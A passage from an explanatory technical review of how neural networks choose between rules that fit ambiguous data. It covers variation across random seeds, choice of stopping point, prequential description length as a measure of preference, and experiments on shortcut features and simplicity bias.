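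*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) later identified a rule that was not one of the two candidates. Smaller transformers eventually combined in-weights and in-context information. They stored each character's label in their weights, but could produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the input, even next to the wrong character. In one test, the researchers swapped the two labels in the input. The networks mostly followed the swapped labels early in training, about half the time later on, and almost never by the end.

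The mixed strategy and copying shared the network's second layer, and a change in the first layer caused the switch between them. Singh and colleagues argue that copying emerged early because the mixed strategy, which developed more slowly, helped to build the shared layer. When the researchers put the exact image of the last character in the input, instead of another drawing of the same character, copying persisted. Which strategy the network uses after long training therefore depends on details of the data.

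### Which stopping point defines the preference?

The length of training is one of the settings that define a learner, so a transformer trained for 500,000 steps and one trained for 50 million are different learners and can have different biases. A measurement at one stopping point therefore doesn't establish the bias of the architecture in general.

The end state of very long training doesn't depend on when the experimenter stopped, but nobody can observe it directly, and a preference that looks settled may still reverse. The end state also depends on the penalty on large weights. The moment when training accuracy becomes perfect is easier to identify, but measuring then is too early to detect structural grokking. A fixed number of steps is simple and reproducible, although one architecture may need more steps than another to reach the same loss.

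Choosing the stopping point with the best score on the disambiguating test set is worse, because it favours the rule the experimenter hoped to find. Csordás and colleagues recommend separate validation and test sets for out-of-distribution generalization, which prevents overfitting to the test questions. This suits researchers who want a network to learn a particular rule, but choosing the stopping point on such a validation set still favours that rule, which is a problem when measuring the network's own preference.

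The most informative result is a curve for each seed that shows how often the network follows each rule during training. A claim that one of two architectures is more biased toward a rule is strongest if the difference holds at the same number of steps, at the same training loss and after much longer training. If the difference holds at only one of these points, the claim should specify which one.

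### Do larger models vary less?

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared language models pretrained with ten different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs used the same text, but the initial weights and the order of the text differed. Runs of the same size had similar average accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests but agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The only two outliers in accuracy were at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

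Larger models do seem to vary less between seeds in other respects. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that runs with different seeds assign to the next word. The runs agreed for a period early in training, then diverged. Runs of the larger models became more similar again later in training, but runs of the smallest models never did.

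Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether Pythia models of the same five sizes, with ten seeds each, could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, while some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, but the timing still varied between seeds. When training stops at a fixed point, a run that would have learned the task later looks the same as one that never would, so some of the variation between seeds may be variation in timing.

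Continuing a sequence has one right answer, however, so this test doesn't involve a choice between rules that fit the data equally well. The grammar experiment of Zhao and colleagues offered such a choice, and its six-layer networks disagreed more sharply than its three-layer ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They replaced part of the final layers with random weights and trained the models further, with multiple-choice exam questions making up 10% of the data. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the scores from different seeds formed two clusters. Some were near 0% because the model did not answer in the required format, while the rest were at least the 25% expected from guessing. All 80 seeds of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. But the larger model was trained for five passes through the data and the smaller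 one for two, so size may not be the only cause. The larger model's scores also formed clusters when exam questions made up a smaller share of the training data. A larger model may need less data to get past the stage at which different seeds give such different results.

For still larger models, most of the evidence concerns fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned models with 7 and 11 billion parameters using three seeds each. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving different answers to the same choice when its wording changes. The fine-tuning seed had a small effect, and models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. But each pretrained model came from a single pretraining run, so the effects of its architecture and pretraining data cannot be separated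 from the effect of its pretraining seed.

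## How does description length measure a learner's preference?

Description length, or code length, can reveal a preference even when no run follows a candidate rule perfectly. Kharitonov and Chaabouni added one candidate rule's answers to the ambiguous training data, calculated the learner's code length for those answers, and repeated this for the other rule. They considered the learner biased towards the rule whose answers had the shorter code length.

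### Why a probability is a code length

A binary code gives each possible message its own string of zeros and ones. There are few short strings, so an efficient code uses them for likely messages. Suppose the messages are four answers with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The best code words are 0, 10, 110 and 111, which are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long. Each length is −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the answer, so the second answer takes −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits.

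For most probabilities, −log₂ p is not a whole number, but Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a long sequence of answers has a code at most one bit longer than the sum of these values. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applies this result to neural networks. A network that outputs probabilities defines a code whose length is the usual classification loss, added up over the examples. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

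### Encoding labels without sending the network

To decode such a code, the receiver needs the same probabilities as the sender, and therefore the same network. Sending the network's weights would take far more bits than sending the labels without it. The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 take 166,000 bits if each of the ten classes gets equal probability. Blier and Ollivier give a figure of more than 428 million bits for the weights of a good classifier, at 32 bits each.

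Prequential coding avoids this cost because the receiver trains an identical network. Both sides have the inputs, but only the sender has the labels. They agree in advance on the architecture, the training procedure, the order of the examples and the random seed. The sender encodes the first label with equal probabilities for all classes. Both sides then train on that example, which gives them the same network, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the second label. The receiver decodes the label, both sides train again on the two examples, and so on to the end. The total cost is

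L(D) = c − Σₜ log p_{t−1}(yₜ | xₜ), for t from 2 to k

Here p_{t−1} is the network trained on the first t − 1 examples, yₜ is the label of input xₜ, and c is the code length of the first label. The experimenter only adds up the losses and doesn't actually send anything. Each loss is measured before the network has trained on that example.

Memorizing labels therefore doesn't shorten the code. A large network can learn random labels perfectly, but it can't predict the next label. Blier and Ollivier prove that almost no set of random labels has a code much shorter than the uniform code.

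The idea of judging an explanation by its length goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed predicting how a string continues by favouring continuations that short programs produce. Jorma Rissanen turned this into a practical principle for choosing statistical models in 1978. Philip Dawid introduced the term "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential", in 1984. Peter Grünwald, in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, traces related ideas to papers by Hjorth (1982) and Rissanen (1984). He compares the prequential method to cross-validation, with the difference that it predicts each outcome exactly once and never uses later data to predict earlier data.

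Blier and Ollivier showed that the method works for deep networks. Their best convolutional network encoded the CIFAR-10 labels in 45,300 bits, about half the length of their best code using variational inference, an older method that encodes the weights approximately.

### An example with four labels

Suppose a learner has trained on ambiguous data and now has to encode four held-out labels, each with two possible values. The two candidate rules disagree on all four. The experimenter runs the procedure once with the labels from rule 1 and once with those from rule 2:

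| Label | Probability under rule 1 | Bits | Probability under rule 2 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.322 | 0.4 | 1.322 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.074 | 0.6 | 0.737 |
| Fourth | 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.8 | 0.322 |
| Total | | 1.41 | | 3.38 |

The learner prefers rule 1 by 1.97 bits. Since code lengths are logarithms, it gives the labels of rule 1 about four times the probability of those of rule 2. The probabilities for the second label do not add up to 1 because they come from two networks, one trained on the first label of rule 1 and the other on the first label of rule 2.

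### Four tasks and four learners

Kharitonov and Chaabouni designed four tasks in which a network reads one string of symbols and writes another:

- **Counting or memorizing.** The only training example maps a string of *l* a's to *l* b's. Given a different number of a's, the network can write that number of b's or always write *l*.
- **Adding or multiplying.** The only example maps *l* a's to 2*l* b's. Given *m* a's, the network can write *m* + *l* b's (add), 2*m* (multiply) or always 2*l* (memorize).
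- **Hierarchical or linear.** Four examples such as "aaaabaaaa" → "b" fit both "write the middle symbol" and "write the fifth symbol". These rules differ on "aabaa", where the middle symbol is b and the fifth is a.
- **Composing or memorizing.** The network learns a separate output for each of 40 symbols, and also sees some of them after the word "thrice", which triples the output. For the remaining symbols, it can apply "thrice" or ignore it.

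Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network and a transformer, each with a one-layer encoder and a one-layer decoder. They ran each learner with 100 seeds. They always encoded the training data first, as one block, because they wanted to measure how the learner extends these examples to new inputs. If they had mixed the held-out answers with the training data, the code length would have measured how well the learner compresses the whole collection. The code length of the first block is the same for every rule and learner, so they subtracted it.

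The table gives the code length in nats, averaged over examples and seeds, and, in brackets, the percentage of seeds that followed the rule perfectly. It covers the longest training example in each of the first two tasks and 36 "thrice" examples in the last.

| Task | Rule | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *l* = 40 | Count | 0.01 (100) | 7.84 (99) | 660.73 (0) | 116.34 (0) |
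| | Memorize | 97.51 (0) | 121.48 (0) | 0.02 (98) | 11.10 (97) |
| *l* = 20 | Add | 25.42 (0) | 30.26 (0) | 318.12 (0) | 38.77 (0) |
| | Multiply | 0.31 (94) | 1.40 (98) | 346.19 (0) | 50.64 (0) |
| | Memorize | 57.32 (0) | 58.84 (0) | 0.00 (100) | 3.50 (100) |
| Nested symbols | Hierarchical | 31.04 (5) | 26.32 (30) | 202.64 (0) | 4.84 (69) |
| | Linear | 61.84 (0) | 57.20 (0) | 0.00 (100) | 35.04 (0) |
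| "Thrice" | Compose | 42.65 (0) | 62.34 (0) | 1.44 (75) | 147.83 (0) |
| | Memorize | 38.55 (0) | 70.92 (0) | 49.92 (0) | 6.36 (82) |

After training on a single example of length 40, all 100 LSTMs without attention counted correctly. Convolutional networks and transformers almost always wrote 40 b's, whatever the input. Convolutional networks also favoured the linear rule and, with enough examples, composition. Transformers favoured the hierarchical rule but ignored "thrice" for new symbols.

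The LSTMs' preference depended on the length of the example. At length 10, the LSTM without attention preferred memorizing, with a description length of 48.67 nats, to counting, with 88.27. In the second task, 95% of these networks added at length 10 and 94% multiplied at length 20. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that LSTMs switch to multiplication to avoid adding very large numbers. With attention, 97% of LSTMs memorized at length 5. Convolutional networks also changed preference. With only 6 "thrice" examples, their description length was shorter for memorizing (29.66 nats) than for composing (131.63).

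These results contradict the finding from English questions that LSTMs generalize linearly. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the conflict to a training setting called dropout. Changing the network's size mattered less, reversing the preference in three of 136 configurations with different numbers of layers, hidden units and embedding dimensions (the numbers that represent each symbol). In one of the three, the transformer's preference changed from ignoring "thrice" to composition when the embedding grew from 16 numbers to 256.

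### What code length adds to counting seeds

Code length takes into account answers that are nearly right, so it can show a preference even when few networks follow a rule perfectly. When the counting example had length 20, only 7% of LSTMs without attention counted perfectly and none memorized. But the code for counting took 2.49 nats and the code for memorizing took 55.67, which shows a clear preference for counting. Most networks gave high probability to the right count even though they made a mistake somewhere in the test. At length 10, no network followed either rule perfectly, and only the code lengths show that the networks leaned towards memorizing.

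Code length can also rank two rules when the learner follows a third. In the second task, every transformer memorized, so the percentages for adding and multiplying are both zero, but the code for adding is about 12 nats shorter than the code for multiplying.

The difference between the two measures is largest on SCAN, a set of 22,376 navigation commands. In the training set, the word "jump" occurs only on its own, while other verbs also occur in combinations such as "walk twice". A network can either compose, by extending these combinations to "jump", or memorize, by answering every command that contains "jump" with a single jump. The accuracy of LSTMs and transformers rounded to zero for both rules, but the transformer's code took 7,300 nats for the compositional answers and 23,700 for the memorized ones. The LSTMs also favoured composition. Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that a preference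 for memorizing does not explain why these networks fail on SCAN. The transformer that ignored "thrice" had one layer and an embedding of 16 numbers, while this one had four layers and an embedding of 64, so these differences, as well as the task, may explain their opposite preferences.

### Preference and speed of learning

The SCAN result has another possible explanation. Kharitonov and Chaabouni sent the answers in blocks of 1,024, so the networks had trained on many "jump" combinations before they encoded the last blocks. The compositional code may be short partly because the networks learned the pattern quickly once they had seen examples of it.

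Description length combines how a network generalizes from the ambiguous data with how fast it learns the rule, to a degree that depends on the block size. If the sender transmits all the held-out answers as one block, the code length is the trained network's loss on them, which measures only generalization from the ambiguous data. With smaller blocks, the network trains on some of the rule's answers before encoding the rest, so the total also depends on how fast it learns the rule. In the four-label example, the learner shows no preference at the first label, and its whole preference of 1.97 bits comes from the other three.

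The total code length can be lower for a rule that the trained network would not follow. Suppose the network gives probability 0.2 to the first label of rule 1, and then 0.99 to each of the next three after learning from the earlier ones. The code for these labels is 2.37 bits long. Under rule 2 the probabilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the code is 2.53 bits long. Rule 1 has the shorter code, although the network would have followed rule 2 on the first input.

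Kharitonov and Chaabouni separated the two effects in a larger version of the "thrice" task, with 1,000 symbols. They added ten "thrice" examples at a time and measured the average code length of the remaining compositional answers. For convolutional networks, this average fell close to zero after only about 20 examples. Transformers barely improved. LSTMs without attention started with longer codes than transformers but had shorter ones after 120 examples, a reversal that a single total would not show.

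Early predictions can dominate the total code length even in long sequences. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) combined three handwritten digits into one image, using a separate color channel for each, and labeled the image with the red digit. After full training on 100,000 images, networks that received the red, green and blue channels classified new images about as well as networks that received only red. But the red-only networks' code was about 300 nats shorter, and almost all of the difference arose in the first 2,000 images, while the other networks were still learning to ignore green and blue.

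*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes the total description length as the area under a learning curve. Experimenters can publish the curve along with its area, so that readers can also see the loss before the first held-out answer and how quickly it falls.

### Order, blocks and retraining

A learner that updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and treated the examples as independent given the rule being learned, would get the same total description length whatever order the examples came in. Neural networks don't, because one example may teach them more about the rule than another. Kharitonov and Chaabouni averaged over random orders. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) advise using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several.

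Retraining after every label is practical only for tiny datasets. Blier and Ollivier retrained after 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960 images. Retraining in blocks usually lengthens the code, because the model predicts the last label in a block without having trained on the others in that block. When comparing rules, block size also changes the balance between preference and speed, so two studies with different block sizes measure somewhat different things.

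Retraining from new random weights takes a lot of compute, but continuing from the previous network gives a different learner. Networks that start from weights trained on part of the data often generalize worse than networks trained on all of it from the beginning, which researchers call the warm-start problem. Kharitonov and Chaabouni always restarted from the same initial weights, so this problem does not affect their results.

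### Overconfident predictions

Confident mistakes add many bits to the code length. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 1%, encoding the label takes 6.6 bits. At a probability of one in a million, it takes 19.9 bits, even though the network makes the same wrong choice in both cases.

Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, found that large networks trained on small datasets tend to become overconfident in this way. As training continued, the networks' loss on new images rose sharply while their error rate stayed about the same. The researchers corrected this with temperature calibration, which multiplies a network's output scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. They chose the number using images set aside for the purpose. Calibration doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so it doesn't affect which rule a network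 follows, but it can change the code length a great deal.

This makes comparisons between architectures risky. In the counting task, convolutional networks and transformers both memorized in at least 97% of runs, but the description length under the counting rule was 661 nats for the convolutional networks and 116 for the transformers. The difference could come from a stronger bias or only from greater confidence. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained for 3,000 passes on a single example, which makes overconfidence likely. Within one architecture, the order of two rules' description lengths is safer evidence than the size of the gap between them.

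Overconfidence also affects the early blocks of a long sequence. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best network did worse than the uniform code for about the first 1,000 images, and needed 5,000 to make up the difference. When they chose the best number of training passes separately for each block, the total for the same architecture fell from 45,300 to 34,900 bits, including the few bits needed to send these choices.

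### Cheaper estimates

Bornschein and colleagues (2022) compared repeated retraining with methods that train a single network continuously. In the most efficient method, the network encodes each new batch of examples, then trains on it and on earlier examples so that it doesn't forget them. To avoid holding all earlier data in memory, the program reads them from disk through several pointers, each of which moves through the sequence and sometimes jumps back to the start. Calibration needs no separate images because the program uses each new batch first to measure the loss, then to adjust the temperature, and then to train the weights.

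This method gave the shortest codes at nearly every computing budget on four image datasets. The exception was CIFAR-100, where retraining from scratch gave shorter codes at the largest budgets, probably because of the warm-start problem. On CIFAR-10, the method encoded the labels in 22,100 nats, compared with 31,400 for a similar network in Blier and Ollivier's experiment.

Much of this gain came from details of training. Calibration, slightly softened target labels and a rescaling of the convolutional weights together cut one network's code length from 32,400 to 23,300 nats, so absolute code length is a poor measure of an architecture's bias. An estimate that takes less compute than full retraining may be good enough for comparing two rules under the same procedure, though nobody seems to have checked whether it ranks rules in the same order as full retraining does.

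Prequential code lengths also overstate how much information a network has to acquire. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) finds that they are typically several times larger than estimates from requential coding, in which a changing teacher model guides the network.

### Does the rule with the shorter code win?

Kharitonov and Chaabouni hypothesize that a short code for a rule indicates a bias toward that rule. Nothing in their training procedure rewards short descriptions, so the hypothesis could have failed. Their main experiments supported it. Wherever at least one seed followed a rule perfectly, the rule that the most seeds followed also had the shortest code.

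Some of the variations they tried were exceptions. With ten layers, 47% of LSTMs without attention memorized the counting example and 6% counted, yet the average code was shorter for counting, at 16.89 nats against 22.02 for memorization. The difference came from only 20 seeds and was not statistically significant. But the average also includes losses from the roughly half of these networks that followed neither rule, so a shorter average code for a rule doesn't guarantee that most runs will follow it.

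Evidence from ordinary test data is stronger but concerns a different question. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) subtract the final network's loss on the training labels from the prequential code length. The remainder, called the regret, is the extra code length that comes from not knowing the labels in advance. Across 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. Yang, Shi and colleagues also prove that the regret limits this kind of gap if the network fits its training labels well without memorizing them too strongly, but they cannot check this condition directly. Their test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the result doesn't show which of two rules a network will follow when the rules give different answers.

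Kharitonov and Chaabouni also interpret their results as a preference for the simplest explanation, in line with Solomonoff's theory. The measurement doesn't establish this, because it uses the learner's own predictions. A rule counts as "simple" here if the learner easily predicts data that follow it, so simplicity can't independently explain why the learner prefers that rule.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that shows how far the two meanings of "simple" can diverge. For any computable learner, a program can generate a sequence of zeros and ones by always choosing a digit that the learner gives a probability of at most one half. The learner then needs at least one bit to encode each digit, however long the sequence gets, although a fixed program produces the whole sequence.

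### Later uses

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) later applied the same calculation to probes, small classifiers that test what information a larger network's internal representations contain. A short code indicates that the probe can extract the information easily, which its accuracy alone may not reveal.

Donoway and colleagues use description length to study whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had. They start with the prequential code length and subtract the final model's test loss multiplied by the number of training examples. The result estimates how much useful information the model absorbed from the data. It is close to zero for random labels, because nothing learned from them helps with new examples.

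*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits needed to describe a rule separately from the bits needed to encode the labels that the rule fails to predict. The aim is to forecast which rule a network will use with a given amount of data.

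## Does the preferred rule change as the training set grows?

A simple rule that is sometimes wrong can describe a small dataset in fewer bits than a complex rule that is always right. As the dataset grows, the mistakes add up, and eventually the complex rule gives the shorter description. The two-part description length makes this trade-off exact by counting the bits for the rule and the bits for the labels separately:

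total cost = L(rule) − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, rule)

Here L(rule) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The prequential code combines both bit counts in one total, because the sender never transmits the rule itself.

Even the best possible rule may leave some labels uncertain. This uncertainty adds the same number of bits to every rule's total, so a comparison needs to count only the extra bits per example, d, that a rule loses relative to the best possible one. For N examples, the total to compare is L(rule) + N·d.

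Suppose a simple rule takes 50 bits to describe and has an average loss of 0.2 bits per example, while a complex rule takes 250 bits and has zero loss. A yes/no rule has a loss of about 0.2 bits per example if it is wrong 3% of the time and assigns 97% probability to each answer it gives.

| Examples | Cost of the simple rule | Cost of the complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 bits | 250 bits |
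| 500 | 150 bits | 250 bits |
| 1,000 | 250 bits | 250 bits |
| 5,000 | 1,050 bits | 250 bits |

The preference should switch when description length plus total training loss is the same for both rules. To find that point, divide the difference in description length by the difference in loss per example, which gives (250 − 50) / (0.2 − 0) = 1,000 examples. If the simple rule lost only 0.1 bits per example, the switch would come at 2,000 examples.

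If both rules fit every training example perfectly, neither needs extra bits to encode errors, and the simpler rule is preferred at every training set size. The preference can then change only if one rule's description grows with the data, as it does for memorization, which has to list the cases it covers. This may be why Kharitonov and Chaabouni's convolutional networks favoured memorizing after 6 "thrice" examples and composing after 36.

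### A test with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested whether trained networks switch rules where this calculation predicts. The networks decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The digit's shape determines the label, but the experimenters can reverse a share of the labels at random. Each digit is red or green, and the images come from two groups, called environments. Red goes with the label "5 or more" in one environment, and green goes with it in the other.

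Some images also carry a watermark, a random pattern in the rightmost column of pixels. Each environment has its own set of patterns. The watermark alone does not predict the label, but it identifies the environment, and the environment and colour together determine the label exactly. To use this cue, a network has to memorize all the patterns.

The main comparison used two settings. The first had no watermarks or reversed labels, and three quarters of the images came from one environment. Colour alone predicted 75% of the labels, with a loss of 0.81 bits per example, while shape predicted all of them. In the second, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The experimenters reversed 15% of the labels, so the shape rule had a loss of 0.61 bits per example. The watermark and colour together had zero loss, but using them required memorizing 100 patterns.

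Nobody can write down the shortest description of a rule like "the shape is at least a 5", so Marty and colleagues estimated it from learning curves. For each feature, they shuffled all the others so that only that feature predicted the label. They then trained networks on more and more of these images, starting from random weights each time, and added up the loss above its final level:

L(rule) ≈ Σᵢ [log p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

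Here pᵢ is the network that encodes label i, trained only on earlier examples, and p_N is the final network. By this measure, a rule has a short description if a network learns it from few examples. The loss per example came from testing the same networks on new images from the original mixture. The calculation also included half-learned versions of each rule, which have shorter descriptions but are less accurate. At each training set size, the predicted feature is the one whose best version has the smallest sum of description length and loss over all the examples.

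To observe the switches, they trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on the full images. They shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. A switch occurred where shuffling the new feature began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the old one. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across settings with different amounts of noise and between 1 and 100 watermark patterns per environment. Networks switched away from a feature sooner when it was noisier, and switched to the watermark later when there were more patterns.

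The networks changed more gradually than predicted. Each candidate rule in the calculation used one feature and ignored the other, so the prediction jumps from one rule to the other, whereas a real network can use both features to some degree.

The agreement is impressive because Marty and colleagues measured how many examples each feature takes to learn in networks trained on one feature at a time, then tested networks that could use more than one. The result supports the idea that the feature a network uses depends on a trade-off between how many examples the feature takes to learn and how well it predicts. However, they tested only one architecture, so they did not check whether a convolutional network that learned shapes from fewer examples would stop relying on colour at a smaller training set size, as it should.

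### More data can remove a shortcut or add one

In the first setting, networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on many. Colour is a shortcut that fails when the mix of environments changes, so this is the familiar case in which more data helps networks avoid a shortcut.

In the second setting, more data eventually did harm. Networks relied on shape most at intermediate training set sizes. With more data, they shifted to the watermark and colour, which predict the training labels better but fail in an environment with unfamiliar watermarks. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes keep a network from learning an unreliable cue.

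If a dataset contains both kinds of cue, the reliable rule, shape, should be preferred only when the training set is between two sizes. Colour should be preferred in smaller sets, which have too little data to justify describing the shape, and watermarks in larger sets, which have enough data to justify describing them. More varied environments reduce the lower limit by making colour less predictive, and more watermark patterns raise the upper limit.

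### Predicting which feature a model will use

An experimenter can also fix the dataset size and vary how strongly the data count against the simple rule. With 2,000 examples and the 200-bit difference from the earlier calculation, the complex rule is preferred once the simple rule fits the data worse by more than 0.1 bits per example.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) varies the evidence against a spurious feature. A target feature always predicts the label, and the spurious feature usually occurs with it. Some training examples contain only the spurious feature and have the negative label, and their share of the dataset measures the evidence. The paper's other predictor of which feature a model will use is extractability, or how easily a classifier learns to detect a feature, measured by prequential code length. The target's relative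 extractability is the code length for the spurious feature divided by the code length for the target.

In the first experiment, an LSTM was trained on lists of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the spurious feature. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect as the 2, the network learned to ignore the spurious feature once 0.1% of the examples contradicted it. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the spurious feature.

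These code lengths are not literal measures of complexity. Encoding the 200,000 yes/no labels for detecting the match took 398,000 bits, about twice as many as guessing would take, because classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted.

The main experiment used 20 sets of English sentences, which a model had to classify as grammatical or not. In one set, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, while the same sentence with "wounds" has only the spurious one. For each set, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of contradicting examples at which a fine-tuned model classified sentences almost perfectly.

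The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the less evidence the pretrained language models needed to use it. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was the easier feature, models used it even on strictly ambiguous data, where no training example separated the two features. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models trained by reward.

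Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Showing this would require changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning. Pretraining seems to make a similar change. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on ambiguous sentences and found that they preferred grammatical features over superficial ones only after abundant pretraining. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining stores structure in the weights, which makes complex rules easier to learn later. The switching point then depends on the amount of pretraining data as well as the size of the fine-tuning set.

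### Separating what was learned from what stays unpredictable

If labels contain noise, the prequential code length grows without limit as the dataset grows, because every new label adds some bits however well the network has learned. Comparisons at one dataset size can then mislead. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this for representations, the forms in which data reach a classifier.

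In their simplest example, the label is the parity of certain bits in a string. One representation is a noisy copy of the label that is right, say, 90% of the time, and the other is the string itself. The noisy copy gives 90% accuracy immediately and never more. The string is useless at first, but a learner can usually work out the exact rule from slightly more examples than the string has bits.

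The same reversal occurs with real data. With 60 handwritten digits, features from a network trained to compress and reconstruct digits gave a shorter code (94 nats) than features from a convolutional network trained on photographs (123 nats). With 31,936 digits, the features from the network trained on photographs gave the shorter code, at 2,165 nats compared with 4,898.

Whitney and colleagues therefore choose a tolerance ε, a loss low enough to count as solving the task, and add up only the loss above it. They call the result the surplus description length:

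SDL = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

Here L(i) is the expected loss on new data after training on i examples. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1 nats, the photograph features had a surplus of 261 nats. The reconstruction features had not reached the tolerance even with all the digits, so their surplus was at least 1,705 nats. With 60 digits, the method gives only lower bounds, and it is indeed too early to choose. Once a learner has reached the tolerance, more data don't change its surplus, provided its loss does not rise again. But the ranking can now depend on ε. In the parity example, a loose tolerance favours the noisy copy and a strict one rules it out.

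The excess description length of Donoway and colleagues replaces the tolerance with the final model's own test loss, L_test:

EDL = −Σᵢ log p_{i−1}(yᵢ | xᵢ) − n·L_test

The test loss after training on n examples is easy to measure, unlike the best achievable loss. But using it makes the result depend on how well training went, so two training procedures can give different values for the same data.

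The excess is close to zero for random labels, and it can be negative if the network makes confident but wrong predictions on new examples. Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with several other toy cases.

A single label can sometimes eliminate all but one of many possible rules. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them outputs "yes" for a certain input. If the correct label is "yes", it removes all 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule. Such labels are rare, and on average a yes/no label can't provide more than one bit.

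A rule that helps only on rare inputs needs many examples to offset a longer description. If it saves one bit on 2% of inputs, it saves 0.02 bits per example on average, so it takes 10,000 examples to offset 200 extra bits of description. Some tasks also require a network to see many separate facts before it can generalize. With 50 equally common facts, it takes about 225 random examples on average to see each at least once, because repeats become more common as fewer facts remain unseen. The network may also learn only the format of the answer from the first examples, so Donoway and colleagues advise measuring the loss on the answer alone.

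*From Entropy to Epiplexity* returns to the two-part code and adds a limit on computing time. Among all programs that run within time T, let P* be the one that minimizes its own length plus the expected code length of the data X:

P* = arg min { |P| + E[−log₂ P(X)] }

The epiplexity of the data is |P*|, the length of this program, and measures the structure an observer with that much time can learn. The time-bounded entropy is the expected code length under P*, and measures what remains unpredictable.

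The time limit matters for data that only look random. A short program can produce pseudorandom numbers, but no fast program can predict them without the starting key, so their entropy is close to the maximum and their epiplexity is close to zero. Researchers also tested language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update by a fixed local rule. The models had to predict a row after 48 updates. They quickly learned one rule, made no progress on a second, and kept improving on a third as computing power grew. Only the third had high epiplexity, although all three rules are equally short.

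The practical estimate of epiplexity is again the area under the loss curve and above its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* calls this estimate not rigorous, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another. Epiplexity typically grows with the dataset and the computing budget, since more data can justify a longer program. The amount of structure to learn therefore depends on data size, as the preferred rule does.

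### Do networks behave as optimal compressors?

Some theory supports the comparison. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that minimizing the loss plus a suitably weighted penalty on large weights gives nearly the shortest possible two-part code as tasks become more complex. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops objectives with a similar guarantee for transformers. Both results assume that training finds the best solution, which ordinary training may not do.

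Experiments on small formal languages count against the idea. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) started from recurrent networks that already solved each task perfectly and tested whether further optimization preserved the solution. For strings of matched parentheses, the perfect network took 113 bits to describe and encoded the training data in 1,544 bits. A search that minimized the loss plus a penalty on squared weights moved to a network that encoded the data in 65 fewer bits (1,479) but took 1,027 more bits to describe (1,140). Its test loss was 10.7% above the optimum. A search that minimized the sum of the two lengths kept a 113-bit network.

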